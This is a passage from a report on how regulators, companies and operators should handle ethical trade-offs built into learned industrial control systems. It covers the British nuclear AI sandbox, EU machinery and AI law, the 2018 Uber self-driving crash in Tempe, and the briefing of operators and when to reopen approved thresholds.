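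There is no good evidence yet that any of these remedies makes an ethics assurance case more accurate. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) is based on interviews with people who had prepared assurance cases for real systems. It describes how they come to trust a case, not whether that trust is justified, and presents its findings as a theory that still needs confirmation. These remedies seem sensible, and recording a counter-argument takes little effort, but a company should not assume that the remedies have worked.

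A company can get some evidence of its own about how well the challengers check the register by planting mistakes in the copy it gives them. Challengers who find none of the planted mistakes have probably not read the register. Suppose instead that the company plants ten, such as a wrong threshold for start-up or a group left out of the harms, and the challengers find six along with nine genuine mistakes. If genuine mistakes are about as easy to find as planted ones, the challengers found about 60 per cent of both, so there were about 15 genuine mistakes and about six remain. This estimate is rough, and it will be too low if the company plants only obvious mistakes.

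## How a regulator can review the choices

A company can check its own record of ethical choices, but it has a stake in the result, so people who live or work beside the plant will usually want a regulator to check the record too. Regulators have long experience judging whether a shutdown system works, but much less judging whether the threshold that triggers it distributes the danger fairly.

### What regulators are unsure of

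Safety regulators get their powers from laws about harm, so it is unclear how far they may consider fairness. Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), for example, oversees safety, security and safeguards (controls that keep civil nuclear material out of weapons). ONR could clearly object if a controller's threshold exposed contractors to an intolerable risk, but it is less clear whether it could object if everyone's risk was tolerable and contractors bore nearly all of it. Equality law requires British public bodies to consider how their decisions affect protected groups, such as disabled people, but contractors are not one of those groups.

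Regulators also lack examples to compare a system with. British inspectors judge a design partly by whether it follows recognised good practice. According to ONR's *Regulatory sandboxing* (2026), good practice for AI in the nuclear industry is still emerging and has not yet been validated through extensive use and regulatory scrutiny. The *Route Map for regulating and deploying AI/ML systems* (2026), written for ONR by the consultancy Adelard, lists fairness among the principles that governments and institutions commonly publish for AI. But Adelard found very little discussion of how to apply such principles to a real system, and warns that they can conflict and can affect people differently.

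The meaning of a regulator's acceptance is also uncertain when no law has settled the trade-off. An inspector who accepts a safety case in which a plant shuts down at a 1 per cent chance of a leak may mean only that this threshold is lawful, but the company and the public may take the acceptance as an endorsement of that balance. ONR and the Environment Agency are not entirely neutral about such balances either, because they have a duty to enable the companies they regulate to grow as well as to comply with the law.

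### The British nuclear sandbox

In British nuclear regulation, the dutyholder argues in its safety case that its risks are as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP), and the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) assesses the argument. The law mostly sets goals and leaves companies to choose how to meet them, so a company can propose a learned system without waiting for a law about them.

A regulatory sandbox lets regulators and companies work through a proposed technology before anyone applies for permission to use it. In April 2026 ONR reported on a seven-month sandbox that considered two uses of image analysis brought by four dutyholders. In both, people label the training images, and the software stops learning before it enters service.

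Rolls-Royce Submarines and the company building the Hinkley Point C power station want to use AI to inspect radiographs of welds. One component separates films that show defects from clear ones, and another decides which defects need action. A human radiographer then reviews the films flagged as having actionable defects and only a sample of the others. The target is the current industry standard, a 90 per cent probability of detecting an actionable defect at a 95 per cent confidence level.

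Sellafield and Nuclear Restoration Services want to characterise nuclear waste. One system would film sludge as it drops, estimate how runny it is, and advise an operator how far to fill a storage skip. Another picks out particular items so that the plant can separate intermediate-level from low-level waste. Its detection performance is about 80 per cent. The existing manual process, which combines careful inspection with gamma-ray checks, puts no waste in the wrong category. The aim is to sort faster while still making no such errors.

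The participants found no fundamental reason why either use would be incompatible with existing regulation, although meeting the requirements would depend on the detailed design. ONR comes closest to a value judgement when it describes the balance between false alarms and missed defects as a possible trade-off between efficiency and safety. It expects companies to consider this balance when they specify the system, but does not suggest where it should lie or who should help decide it.

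According to the published details, the weld software's developers train and test it only on images of defects. Such a test cannot measure how often the software would reject a sound weld, so nobody can yet calculate how many sound welds would be rejected for each extra defect found. The 90 per cent target also applies to the software, not to the whole inspection. If the software finds 90 per cent of actionable defects and the radiographer independently confirms 90 per cent of those, together they find only 81 per cent. A radiographer who has been shown where to look may do better, and checking the sample of cleared films will recover a few more defects.

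The waste sorter raises a similar question. Its separate gamma detector verifies the items the AI has identified. If the detector checks only those items, it can correct the AI's false alarms but cannot find items the AI missed.

ONR states that its report "does not represent a formal regulatory position". The report's findings rest on limited information about two applications, and a separate, independent team would assess any real proposal. A company therefore can't cite the sandbox as approval of how it balances missed defects against needless repairs.

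### Weighing new risks against benefits

ONR also commissioned a study of AI safety from Adelard, and the final version appeared in March 2026. Adelard holds that a company must show that the benefits of using AI outweigh the risks it introduces, and that the remaining risks are ALARP. The comparison of benefits and risks depends on what the AI is for.

AI offers the greatest potential benefit when it performs a function that nothing else can, but it is also hardest to check then, because neither an operator nor a conventional monitor may be able to tell whether its output is right. When AI improves on existing equipment, a slight gain on some inputs is unlikely to justify serious new ways of failing, unless other equipment can keep its outputs within a safe range. Even a real gain can be offset by new problems, as when an AI that detects faults earlier also causes more needless trips. When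 AI takes over a dangerous task from a person, the company has to compare the danger of the task with the dangers of the AI failing and of sending people in to recover from the failure.

This comparison is useful, but it covers total risks and benefits and can miss who bears them. Suppose five operators do a task that gives each a 1 in 50,000 chance of being killed in a year, or 0.0001 expected deaths in total. A robot replaces them but gets stuck twice a year. Each time, the same two contractors go in to free it, at a risk of 1 in 100,000 each. Expected deaths fall by 60 per cent, to 0.00004 a year, but each contractor now faces the same annual risk as each operator did before. That may still be a good change, but a company could complete the comparison without noticing that the risk had moved to other people.

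Adelard gives regulators a sound technical reason to ask about weights. For a system trained by reinforcement learning, it asks for evidence that the reward function correctly represents the requirements, so that meeting all of them earns the best score. An inspector cannot check this without seeing the reward function, which suppliers often keep private. Adelard also says operators need "ethical literacy" to recognise moral concerns. This might help an operator notice an unfair pattern, but operators seldom choose the weights and may have no power to change them.

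### The principles of three nuclear regulators

The nuclear regulators of Canada, Britain and the United States set out shared principles in *Considerations for developing artificial intelligence systems in nuclear applications* (2024). They say that the paper is neither a set of requirements nor guidance, and that one regulator's acceptance of a system would not bind the others.

The paper deals with priorities more directly than the sandbox report. It says that developers should be able to verify, before a system enters service, that its decision-making algorithms give safety top priority. It also raises the question of how operators will confirm this later. A reviewer can use the principle to open a discussion but, as with "safety before output", cannot apply it literally. The company would still have to explain how much output it gives up for how much safety, and the answer would again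 be a threshold or weight.

The three regulators openly accept some trade-offs. Their example is a glove box, a sealed container in which operators handle hazardous material through built-in gloves. If AI took over the work, the risk of it damaging the container might be negligible compared with the benefit of a lower radiation dose to operators. The regulators discuss ethics in general only briefly, mentioning individual rights, privacy, non-discrimination and humane decision-making. They say that developers need tools to assess a model against ethical standards, but they don't propose any.

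A system with no safety role can still affect safety. In another of their examples, AI software analyses maintenance records for a power station's turbine and recommends less maintenance. The turbine then trips more often, which shuts down the reactor more often and puts extra demands on its safety systems. The software may be doing what its owner wanted, which was to save money on maintenance.

The three regulators sort AI systems by how autonomous they are and how much a failure would matter, and Adelard's route map builds on that scheme. But embedded ethical choices often cause harm when the system works as intended. A controller that always cuts power to the same district first has not failed, so a scheme that grades systems by the consequences of failure could give it little attention.

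### Learned safety functions in EU law

One of the two main EU laws that affect learned safety functions in industry is the Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), which covers machines and their safety components. It applies from 20 January 2027, according to *How the EU Machinery Regulation will affect your business*, by the Swedish research institute RISE. Control systems with "self-evolving" behaviour must keep the machine within its defined task and space, record data about safety-related decisions and store it for a year, and allow people to correct the machine at any time. An outside body must assess safety functions that rely on self-evolving machine learning. The term "self-evolving" clearly fits a system that keeps learning in service, but it is less certain whether it covers a trained network that no longer changes.

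The AI Act of 2024 covers AI in general. Its strictest requirements apply to "high-risk" systems and include risk management, suitable training data, documentation, logs, human oversight and accuracy. These requirements were also due to apply to machinery, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI and in force since 27 July 2026, changed that arrangement and the dates. The Machinery Regulation is now the main framework for AI that performs a safety function in a machine, according to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026).

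| Where the learned safety function is used | Source of the requirements | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Machinery | Machinery Regulation as adopted in 2023 | From 20 January 2027 |
| Machinery | High-risk AI requirements that the European Commission must add to the Machinery Regulation | By 2 August 2028 |
| Supply of electricity, gas, heating or water | AI Act | From 2 December 2027 |
| Other products that remain fully under the AI Act, such as lifts and pressure equipment | AI Act | From 2 August 2028 |

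Trains come under separate railway law, and EU lawmakers need only take the AI Act's requirements into account when they write new rules for trains.

The amendment also changes the definition of a safety component. AI used only for non-safety aspects of optimisation, convenience or quality control no longer counts, but any AI counts if its failure or malfunction would endanger health and safety. An energy-saving controller may therefore qualify even if its supplier never intended it to protect anyone. A controller that works correctly but gradually raises the risk, like the turbine software, is harder to fit within the definition.

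Companies have few technical standards to follow. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, reports that European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They have since published one harmonised standard for the Act, on quality management, and are still developing the rest. Until the Machinery Regulation has its own AI standards, manufacturers can use those written for the AI Act as evidence that they comply.

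In *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers*, European trade union leaders Ståhl and Romani (2026) object that the change leaves workers' safeguards uncertain until August 2028, and argue that standards cannot create protections that legislation does not guarantee. They imagine a forklift whose AI fails to recognise a pedestrian and never applies the emergency brake. The driver has no record that could show whether the sensors or the training data were at fault. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act*, a legal commentary, describes the protection as moved rather than dropped, because the Commission must ensure a level of protection consistent with the AI Act.

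The commentary is right about most of the technical requirements. But the list that the Commission must carry over leaves out the AI Act's duty on employers to inform workers before using high-risk AI at work. Older EU health and safety law still requires employers to consult workers about new technology, so workers would still have some say. The record that the Machinery Regulation requires manufacturers to keep for one year would also help explain an accident like the forklift's, but they have to keep it for the authorities, not for drivers or their representatives.

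### How far each regime reaches value judgements

The AI Act comes closest to requiring a value register. A supplier's technical documentation must describe what the system is designed to optimise, how much its parameters matter, and which trade-offs the supplier made when choosing technical solutions to meet the Act's requirements. That description could include the weight the system gives to emissions. The Commission must reflect the relevant documentation rules in the requirements it adds for machinery, so machine builders may have to provide similar documentation by August 2028.

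But the documentation covers the supplier's technical solutions, and a supplier could complete it without saying which district loses power first. For AI in electricity, gas, heating and water supply, suppliers assess their own compliance, and an authority may never ask to see the file. The Act also requires some organisations to assess how a high-risk system would affect people's fundamental rights before using it, but exempts systems in these utilities.

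| Regime | Closest it comes to a value judgement | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| British ALARP test | Whether the cost of a further safety measure would be grossly disproportionate | Binding |
| Principles of the three nuclear regulators | Whether safety is the top priority in the algorithm | None |
| EU Machinery Regulation | Which limits keep the machine's behaviour safe | Binding from January 2027 |
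| EU AI Act | What the system optimises, and trade-offs in meeting the Act's requirements | Binding from December 2027 or August 2028 |

The British test requires a company to compare safety with cost, and HSE's numerical limits on individual risk partly protect people who might otherwise bear too much of it. But none of the four requires a company to justify how it shares the remaining risk among workers, contractors and neighbours.

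### A review procedure

No regulator has adopted the procedure below, and nobody has tested it as a whole. It combines ordinary safety assessment, the value register, and the concern for affected people taken from PRAISE, the template for an ethics assurance case. A regulator could use most of the procedure under existing powers wherever a choice affects safety, but might need new powers to require changes for fairness alone.

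The reviewers need the register, the software version that will enter service, and access to the simulator. ONR found that assessing AI takes knowledge of both the technology and the particular application, so one specialist is unlikely to be enough. Staff who helped the company develop its case should not decide whether to accept it.

Fully reviewing every controller would take too much time and work. In the sandbox, discussing two uses took seven months and involved ten partner organisations, and some topics still had to be left for later. Regulators could reserve the full procedure for choices that can kill or seriously injure people, or that expose people outside the company to harm. For other choices, they could check a sample of the registers.

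To check whether the company's search was complete, the reviewers compare the register with the controller's full list of settings, starting with those that usually involve value judgements, such as weights, safe states and time horizons. They then test some of the settings that the company classified as technical. A random sample alone gives weak assurance. Suppose a controller has 400 settings, of which the register lists 25, and the reviewers test 60 randomly chosen settings from the other 375 and find no value judgements. If 17 of the 375 did involve value judgements, a sample of that size would miss them all almost 5 per cent of the time, so the reviewers can be fairly confident only that there are fewer than about 17. They should also look for choices that are not settings, such as leaving a group of people out of the simulator.

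The reviewers should check whether the company heard the people affected. Minutes can prove that a meeting took place, but they don't show whether anyone understood the choice. The reviewers should therefore contact a few people from each group without the company present, including night-shift workers and contractors who have since left. They can ask what the company told them, whether it explained the danger in plain terms, and whether they could still have changed the decision. If the register contains no objections, the reviewers should find out whether the choice was easy or people did not feel free to object.

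**Did the company calculate the implied trade-offs?** The reviewers repeat the calculation with their own assumptions. Weld inspection makes a good example, here with invented numbers. Out of 1,000 welds, 20 have actionable defects:

| Setting | Defects found | Defects missed | Sound welds rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 18 | 2 | 30 |
| More sensitive | 19 | 1 | 80 |

The more sensitive setting finds one more defect and rejects 50 more sound welds. If each needless rejection costs £2,000, the extra detection costs £100,000. A company that keeps the standard setting values the extra detection at less than that. Under the disproportion factor of 10 for high risks to the public, it should change the setting if a missed defect causes more than £10,000 of expected harm. The company may reply that the standard setting detects 90 per cent of defects, as the industry expects. The reviewers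 can then ask whether the industry standard was set with this trade-off between missed defects and needless rejections in mind.

To check whether the tests match the record, the reviewers choose the test cases themselves, concentrate on those near the recorded threshold, and watch the tests or run them on their own copy of the system. They should confirm that the tested version is the one that will enter service. For a learned system, they also need cases that the developers have never used for training or tuning, because the system may do better on those it was developed with than on new ones.

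### Accepting, limiting, returning or referring a choice

The reviewers can accept a choice if the record is complete, the balance is lawful, the company has answered the objections and the test results match the register. The acceptance should state what it covers. For example, it should say whether the regulator considers a threshold right, or only lawful and justified by the company. Neighbours who want to argue for a different threshold need to know which.

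A regulator can accept a choice with limits when the choice is reasonable but has little evidence behind it. ONR recommends stricter controls while a system's reliability is uncertain, which the company can relax as it learns more. A regulator might accept the weld software on condition that a radiographer reads every film at first. The condition needs an end point based on evidence. In the standard setting above, the software misses an actionable defect in about 0.2 per cent of the films it clears. If the radiographer reads 300 cleared films and finds no such defects, the true rate could still be about 1 per cent. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below 0.2 per cent, the radiographer would need to read about 1,500 cleared films and find none. Both calculations assume that the radiographer overlooks nothing.

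Reviewers should return the case if they find an unrecorded choice, a group that nobody consulted or a test that contradicts the register. For example, the gas plant's 3 per cent threshold for start-up was unrecorded, so the company would have to justify or change it. Returning a case does not mean that the company acted badly, and inspectors may return cases more readily if everyone understands that.

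Some disputes will remain even if the company does everything well. Suppose a grid company can protect a hospital district only by cutting off a poorer district twice as often. Both plans are lawful, the calculations are sound, and residents of the two districts disagree. An inspector has no special authority to choose between the plans. The regulator could refer the choice to ministers or ask for a public hearing for both districts. The ministers' decision on Canvey Island is a British precedent.

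Referral is slow, ministers may favour whichever district has more influence, and regulators may be tempted to refer any decision that could make them unpopular. The regulator should therefore have to explain why the law and the evidence do not settle the matter, and set a deadline for an answer. It also has to choose which plan applies in the meantime, which is a value judgement. Later changes to the system or its surroundings may reopen even an accepted choice.

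### Whether regulators should set the values themselves

Some people think a regulator should set the important thresholds itself, not just judge how companies chose them. Companies have an interest in fewer stops, and many of the people at risk are neither their employees nor their customers. Competition strengthens that interest, because a company that accepts more needless stops may lose business to one that accepts fewer. If each company chooses, two similar plants may also protect their neighbours quite differently for no good reason. A public rule can be debated before anyone is hurt. The National Transportation Safety Board's call for federal minimum criteria for bearing alarms reflects this view.

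Others would leave the choice with the dutyholder. Its engineers know the plant better than an inspector does, and a figure that suits one site may be dangerous at another, for example where restarting is riskier. Companies may also stop looking for improvements once they meet a fixed figure. ONR adds that goal-setting law accommodates new technology better than detailed rules, which need time to mature. The delays to the EU's standards support this, but ONR is defending the system it operates, and British companies also lack settled good practice for AI. Leaving the choice with the company also keeps responsibility clear. ONR insists that the dutyholder remains legally accountable even when a contractor supplies the AI.

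Regulators already set some values. An inspector who applies a disproportion factor of 3 for workers and 10 for the public is deciding how much a dutyholder must spend to protect each group. If the inspector keeps that standard private, the dutyholder cannot plan for it and the people at risk cannot challenge it. The case for judging only the dutyholder's reasons is therefore stronger for details that vary from plant to plant than for the standards the regulator applies.

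Governments and regulators could reasonably set and publish the limits on individual risk, the disproportion factors and the rules on whom a company must consult, and leave the dutyholder to choose each threshold within them. Regulators should do more where one company's setting affects others or where many similar settings act together. A single solar plant's owner cannot judge how its voltage trip would affect the whole Iberian grid, and one railway may be reluctant to lower its alarm levels if its competitors keep theirs high. Such settings need a common minimum, or at least a single body with the authority to coordinate them.

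## What operators need to know, and when to reopen a choice

A regulator may have accepted a threshold, and the register may name its owner, but the person supervising the system at three in the morning may know neither. An operator needs the answers to four questions before a shift starts:

1. What will the system do?
2. What is it trading off?
3. May I overrule it?
4. Who answers for the result?

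A fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018 shows what can happen when some of the answers are missing. It involved a road vehicle, but the operator's job was much like that of a control-room operator, who watches an automatic system and steps in when it fails.

### The one-second delay in Tempe

Just before ten on the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car running Uber's self-driving software struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road away from any crosswalk. Rafaela Vasquez sat in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives the sequence:

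| Seconds before impact | Software | Vasquez |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Detects an object and classifies it as a vehicle | Has just looked down |
| 5.2 to 2.5 | Switches between "other", "vehicle" and "bicycle" | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Plans to steer around the object | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Predicts a collision and starts a one-second delay, with no alert | Looks up about 0.2 seconds later |
| 0.2 | Ends the delay, sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
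| 0.02 | | Turns the wheel |

Each change of classification erased the object's tracking history, so the software could not detect that the object was crossing the road. The designers had also not accounted for pedestrians who cross away from a crosswalk, although Uber's training course prepared operators to encounter them.

Uber added the delay because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently and unnecessarily. If avoiding a collision would take very hard braking (more than 7 metres per second squared) or a very abrupt change in braking, the software held off braking for one second. In that time, it could check that the hazard was real, and the operator could take control. After the delay, the software would brake as hard as its limits allowed only if this would prevent the collision. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and slowed the car gradually, even if braking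 harder would have softened the impact.

Both rules are embedded ethical choices. Needless braking carries real risks. Uber's records list 37 crashes and incidents involving its self-driving test cars in the previous year and a half. In 25 of them, another vehicle hit the test car from behind, though not necessarily because the test car had braked needlessly. The delay protected the operator and the drivers behind from false alarms, but it put pedestrians at greater risk when the danger was real. At 43 miles an hour, the car covered about 19 metres during the one-second delay. The NTSB accepted that a momentary delay may be technically reasonable in a system still under development. It was more critical of the rule against braking hard to soften an unavoidable impact.

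Uber also switched off the Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking whenever its own software was driving, partly because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements, assuming the sensors worked ideally. The factory system avoided the collision in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to below 10 miles an hour in the other three.

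### What the operator was and was not told

Uber told its operators to watch the road and the software, to keep their hands just above the wheel and a foot just above the brake, and to take over if they had to avoid a collision. They could take over instantly by steering, braking or accelerating. Their three-week training also covered the system's limitations, but the NTSB describes that part only in general terms, so it is unclear whether operators knew about the delay. One purpose of the delay was to give the operator time to act, but on the night of the crash the car gave Vasquez no signal when the delay began and no other indication that she needed to act.

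Knowing about the delay might not have been enough to save Herzberg. The NTSB found that Vasquez's experience and her knowledge of how to operate the system were not factors in the crash. Her phone account was streaming a television show throughout the trip, and she looked down for about a third of the driving time. An operator watching the road would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice Herzberg and start to respond, while one relying on the alert would have had 0.2 seconds. A good briefing would have given operators both figures.

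Uber had also made lapses of attention more dangerous. About five months before the crash, it cut the number of operators in each car from two to one, which let it run more cars. A camera faced the operator, but supervisors rarely looked at the recordings.

### Who was prosecuted

In March 2019 an Arizona prosecutor found "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber, according to WAMC's *Uber not criminally liable in death of woman hit by self-driving car* (2019). Uber had already settled with Herzberg's family. Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020, according to the Arizona State Law Journal's *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*.

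Vasquez pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment in July 2023, and the judge imposed three years of supervised probation. NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment in pedestrian death* (2023) reports the prosecutor's argument that Vasquez had "one job and one job only", to watch the road. The defence said that Uber should share the blame, because putting her in the car without a second employee made a crash only a matter of time. Her lawyers also disputed what she had been looking at. They said she was looking at a messaging program for Uber employees on her work phone, and that the show was playing on another phone on the passenger seat.

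The NTSB, which doesn't assign legal blame, named the operator's distraction as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors.

### Moral crumple zones

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) argues that the person nearest an automated system can absorb the blame for a failure they had limited control over, much as the front of a car crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. This protects the reputation of the technology and of the people who designed and managed it.

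One of her examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded that there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Newspapers blamed human error. In the Air France crash of 2009, which killed 228 people, ice blocked the airspeed sensors and the autopilot handed control to the pilots. They raised the nose so far that the computer rejected the readings as invalid and the stall warning stopped. Whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the warning started again.

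Not every accident follows this pattern. After the Therac-25 radiation therapy machine gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, the press blamed the computer. Elish points out that the technicians could not see the fault, and that investigators had traced it to the manufacturer before the story became public.

Whether the idea fits Vasquez is debatable. She had more control than the technicians, since she could see the road and the brakes worked, and she broke a rule against using a phone. But she did not choose the delay, disable the Volvo's automatic emergency braking or remove the second operator. She was at fault for not watching the road, but that does not reduce Uber's fault for relying so heavily on one person always watching it. The criminal case dealt only with her fault.

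Research on public attitudes suggests that other operators could face the same treatment, though perhaps not in every case. *Acceptance and Responsibility Attribution Toward Autonomous Ambulances Across Driving Conditions* (2026) cites studies in which people blamed the human for a crash even though the automation limited the human's ability to intervene. It also cites work in which people held the human less responsible as automation increased.

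### Three gaps between a system and the people behind it

*Mind the Gaps* (Burton, Habli and colleagues, 2019) describes three ways autonomous systems break the usual links between people's intentions, their responsibility and compensation for harm.

The semantic gap is the difference between what people want a system to do and what its specification says. Uber presumably wanted its car to avoid everyone on the road, but the software did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

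A responsibility gap opens when nobody meets the normal conditions for deserving blame. According to Burton and colleagues, a person must have had relevant control over what happened and must have understood the action and its likely consequences. Negligent ignorance is no excuse. At Tempe this gap was narrower than it might seem, because Uber trained operators to expect pedestrians away from crosswalks and so could hardly claim not to have foreseen them.

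There is a liability gap when an injured person can't get compensation from anyone. Under English law, if a plant attendant carelessly opens the wrong valve and injures a neighbour, the employer normally has to pay even if it did nothing wrong. A controller is not a legal person and cannot be negligent, so if it opens the same valve, the neighbour has to prove that the company was at fault or that the product was defective. This is difficult when the system has learned its behaviour. Burton and colleagues propose a law that would make the company pay as if the controller were an employee. Otherwise, they argue, companies have an incentive to replace people with machines even where the machines are more dangerous. Britain passed a law in 2018 to make insurers pay for crashes caused by automated vehicles, but it does not cover plants. Herzberg's family received a settlement, so there was apparently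 no liability gap at Tempe.

### Whether an override makes someone responsible

The two conditions in *Mind the Gaps* show why giving the operator a stop button, as companies often do, may not be enough to answer worries about responsibility. Suppose an operator supervises twelve units, and the gas controller on one of them shows a 0.8 per cent chance of a leak. Checking the reading takes 90 seconds, and the gas could ignite within 30 seconds. The operator can stop the plant but can't find out in time whether to do so. If the screen doesn't show the estimate, the operator has no reason to consider stopping the plant.

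Having an override makes operators responsible only for what they could reasonably have noticed, understood and changed in the time they had. They also need permission to use it without fear of punishment. During the AI's first long run at ENEOS Materials, operators phoned to ask whether they could stop it, which suggests that operators can have the formal right to stop a system without feeling free to do so.

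*The Start Button Problem* (2025) argues for a wider kind of responsibility. In its example, a commander who activates an autonomous weapon can't predict each action but can still be blamed, because the commander chose to start the weapon and could foresee that it might make mistakes. This is a good answer to the claim that nobody can be responsible for a learned system, but it doesn't settle who is. Operators seldom decide whether a plant will use a controller, so in industry the argument applies mainly to the managers who put the controller into service.

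*Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026), a study of drone swarms in emergencies, describes a standard for the whole organisation called meaningful human control. The system must respond to the relevant facts and to people's reasons, and someone who understands it must be answerable for it. People can exercise this control by setting limits and priorities beforehand instead of approving every movement, which makes more sense than a stop button for a gas trip that must act within seconds.

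### What experiments show about supervision

In an experiment reported in *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026), 274 people supervised a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies. They had up to seven seconds to choose an action. An AI system blocked options it classified as unsafe, leaving some participants with six options and others with four, two or one. Everyone could also reject all the options. The last emergency always ended in a crash.

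Participants with only one option felt less responsible for the crash than those with more, and they made better decisions faster. Felt responsibility and accuracy did not differ significantly between participants with two, four and six options. Participants could reject every option but did so in fewer than 2 per cent of decisions, probably because doing nothing could not save the drone, so being able to refuse did not give them a real override.

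The experiment provides useful evidence about how an interface affects people's sense of responsibility, but not about whether they deserve blame. The participants were online recruits, presumably with little experience of drones, and no real drone could crash. Except in the final emergency, the AI always left the correct action available, so the experiment does not show whether supervisors would catch a bad recommendation.

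Other research has tested that. Stein (2026), in *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment*, reviews evidence on automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it. In one randomised study across 13 American states, clinicians diagnosed patients from written cases. The results, in percentage points compared with working unaided, were:

| AI advice | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|
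| Accurate | Up 2.9 to 4.4 |
| Systematically biased | Down 11.3 |
| Systematically biased, with explanations | Down 9.1 |

The difference between the last two rows was not statistically significant, so the explanations did not reliably help clinicians notice that the advice was wrong. If the same effects held for a mixture of good and bad advice, an aid that added 2.9 points when right and subtracted 11.3 when wrong would do more harm than good once it was wrong in more than about one case in five.

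People are also bad at predicting their own behaviour. Stein describes pilots who said they would not shut down an engine because of a false automated alert, then did so in a simulator. Training with deliberate automation failures reduces the problem more than warnings do, but doesn't remove it. Working in teams does not seem to help, since teams in one study were no better than individuals at noticing what the automation had missed.

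Accountability seems to help. In experiments that Stein cites, people who felt personally accountable made fewer errors of this kind, but merely following procedure did not have this effect. Operators can feel accountable for a definite task, such as checking every reading above a certain level, without being blamed for a threshold that someone else chose.

None of these experiments involved plant operators supervising a real controller, but Uber's records provide some evidence from real work. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber caught 18 operators breaking its phone policy, even though it checked infrequently, so Vasquez was not the only one whose attention drifted. Uber retrained nine and dismissed nine. After the crash, it went back to two operators per car, removed the braking delay, and installed a camera that alerts an operator who looks away for several seconds.

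### A handover briefing for one trip threshold

Operators should get a full briefing before they first take charge of a system, and a shorter one at each shift change covering anything new or out of service. The example below is for the invented gas plant, after the company has corrected the start-up setting so that the plant trips at 1 per cent in every operating mode.

| Question | What the operator hears |
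|---|---|
| What will the system do? | It shuts down the plant without asking you when the estimated chance of a leak reaches 1%. From 0.4% it shows you the estimate but takes no action. The estimate can be too low in strong wind or when a detector is out of service |
| What is it trading off? | At exactly 1%, about 99 stops in 100 will be needless. Each costs £200,000 and puts the restart crew at a small risk. If the plant keeps running during a real leak, there is a one-in-five chance that the gas ignites and kills the ten people nearby |
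| May I overrule it? | You may stop the plant at any reading without permission, and nobody will penalise you for a needless stop. You may not cancel a trip or raise the threshold |
| Who answers for the result? | Ruth Calder approved the threshold and Owen Pryce maintains it. You answer for checking every reading above 0.4% and reporting it to Pryce. You do not answer for the choice of 1% |

The operator should see the probability of a leak, not just a green or amber light, because people sometimes have evidence that the controller lacks. Suppose the screen shows 0.7 per cent and the operator hears a hiss that is ten times as likely with a leak as without one. The odds of a leak rise from about 0.007 to 0.07, which is a probability of 6.6 per cent. The plant should stop, even though the controller is working as designed.

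The briefing should end with practice. The trainer can show the operator a few readings on a simulator, including one where the estimate is wrong, and ask for a decision. An operator who can recite the threshold but hesitates to stop the plant needs more practice, or more reassurance that they will not be blamed for a needless stop.

### When to reopen an approved choice

The gas plant's register entry already lists some local reasons for reopening its threshold. Five kinds of change should reopen almost any approved choice. The owner and approver need to know about all of them, and others need to know about some:

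| Change | Why it matters | Who else must be told |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers retrain the system | It may behave differently in situations they did not mean to change | Operators, before the new version starts; the regulator, if its approval covers only the old one |
| Someone changes a weight or threshold | A different group may bear more of the harm | Operators, the groups affected and the regulator |
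| A new group comes within reach of the danger | Nobody has counted or consulted them | The new group, before the exposure begins if possible |
| Operators repeatedly overrule the system | They may know something that its designers missed | Every shift, and the engineers who maintain the system |
| An event falls outside the tested range | There is little evidence of what the system will do next time | Operators at once, then the supplier, the regulator and other sites with the same software |

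Adelard warns that retraining can introduce errors that seem unrelated to the change, so it needs particular care. Engineers may have to repeat the hazard analysis as well as the tests, and the old version should normally stay in service until they finish.

A system can also leave its tested range gradually, without anyone altering it. Adelard points out that a learned system's performance depends on how often it meets each kind of situation as well as on which kinds it meets. Suppose a controller makes a mistake in 1 per cent of cases during normal running and 20 per cent during start-up. If start-up makes up 2 per cent of cases, the overall error rate is 1.4 per cent. If the plant then starts and stops more often, so that start-up makes up 20 per cent of cases, the overall rate rises to 4.8 per cent. A reviewer should therefore compare the mix of recent cases with the mix used in testing,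 even if every case looks familiar.

The company needs to decide beforehand how many repeated overrides count as unusual. If operators normally overrule a setting once a year, and each override is independent of the others, three or more in the same quarter would happen by chance only about once in 460 quarters. The reasons matter as much as the count, because operators who keep stopping the plant early may have noticed a danger, while those who keep asking to cancel trips may be dealing with a faulty detector. A log of each decision and the data behind it, like the one proposed for the ethical controller, would help the company tell these cases apart.

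Someone also has to decide how the system runs during the review. If a new group is at risk, the company could use a more cautious threshold until it has consulted that group. After an event outside the tested range, the company may have to return the system to conventional control.

### Quiet workarounds and unquestioning trust

Operators who reject a setting may find a way round it instead of objecting. Someone tired of needless stops could mark a sensitive gas detector as "under maintenance", or adjust the process so that the estimate stays just below 1 per cent. Even if the workaround is sensible because the detector really is faulty, it changes who bears the risk without the approver's knowledge and leaves no override in the log. Managers use workarounds too. Elish notes that workers at Three Mile Island had instructions to test valves and record the tests in a way that cut corners to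 save time and money.

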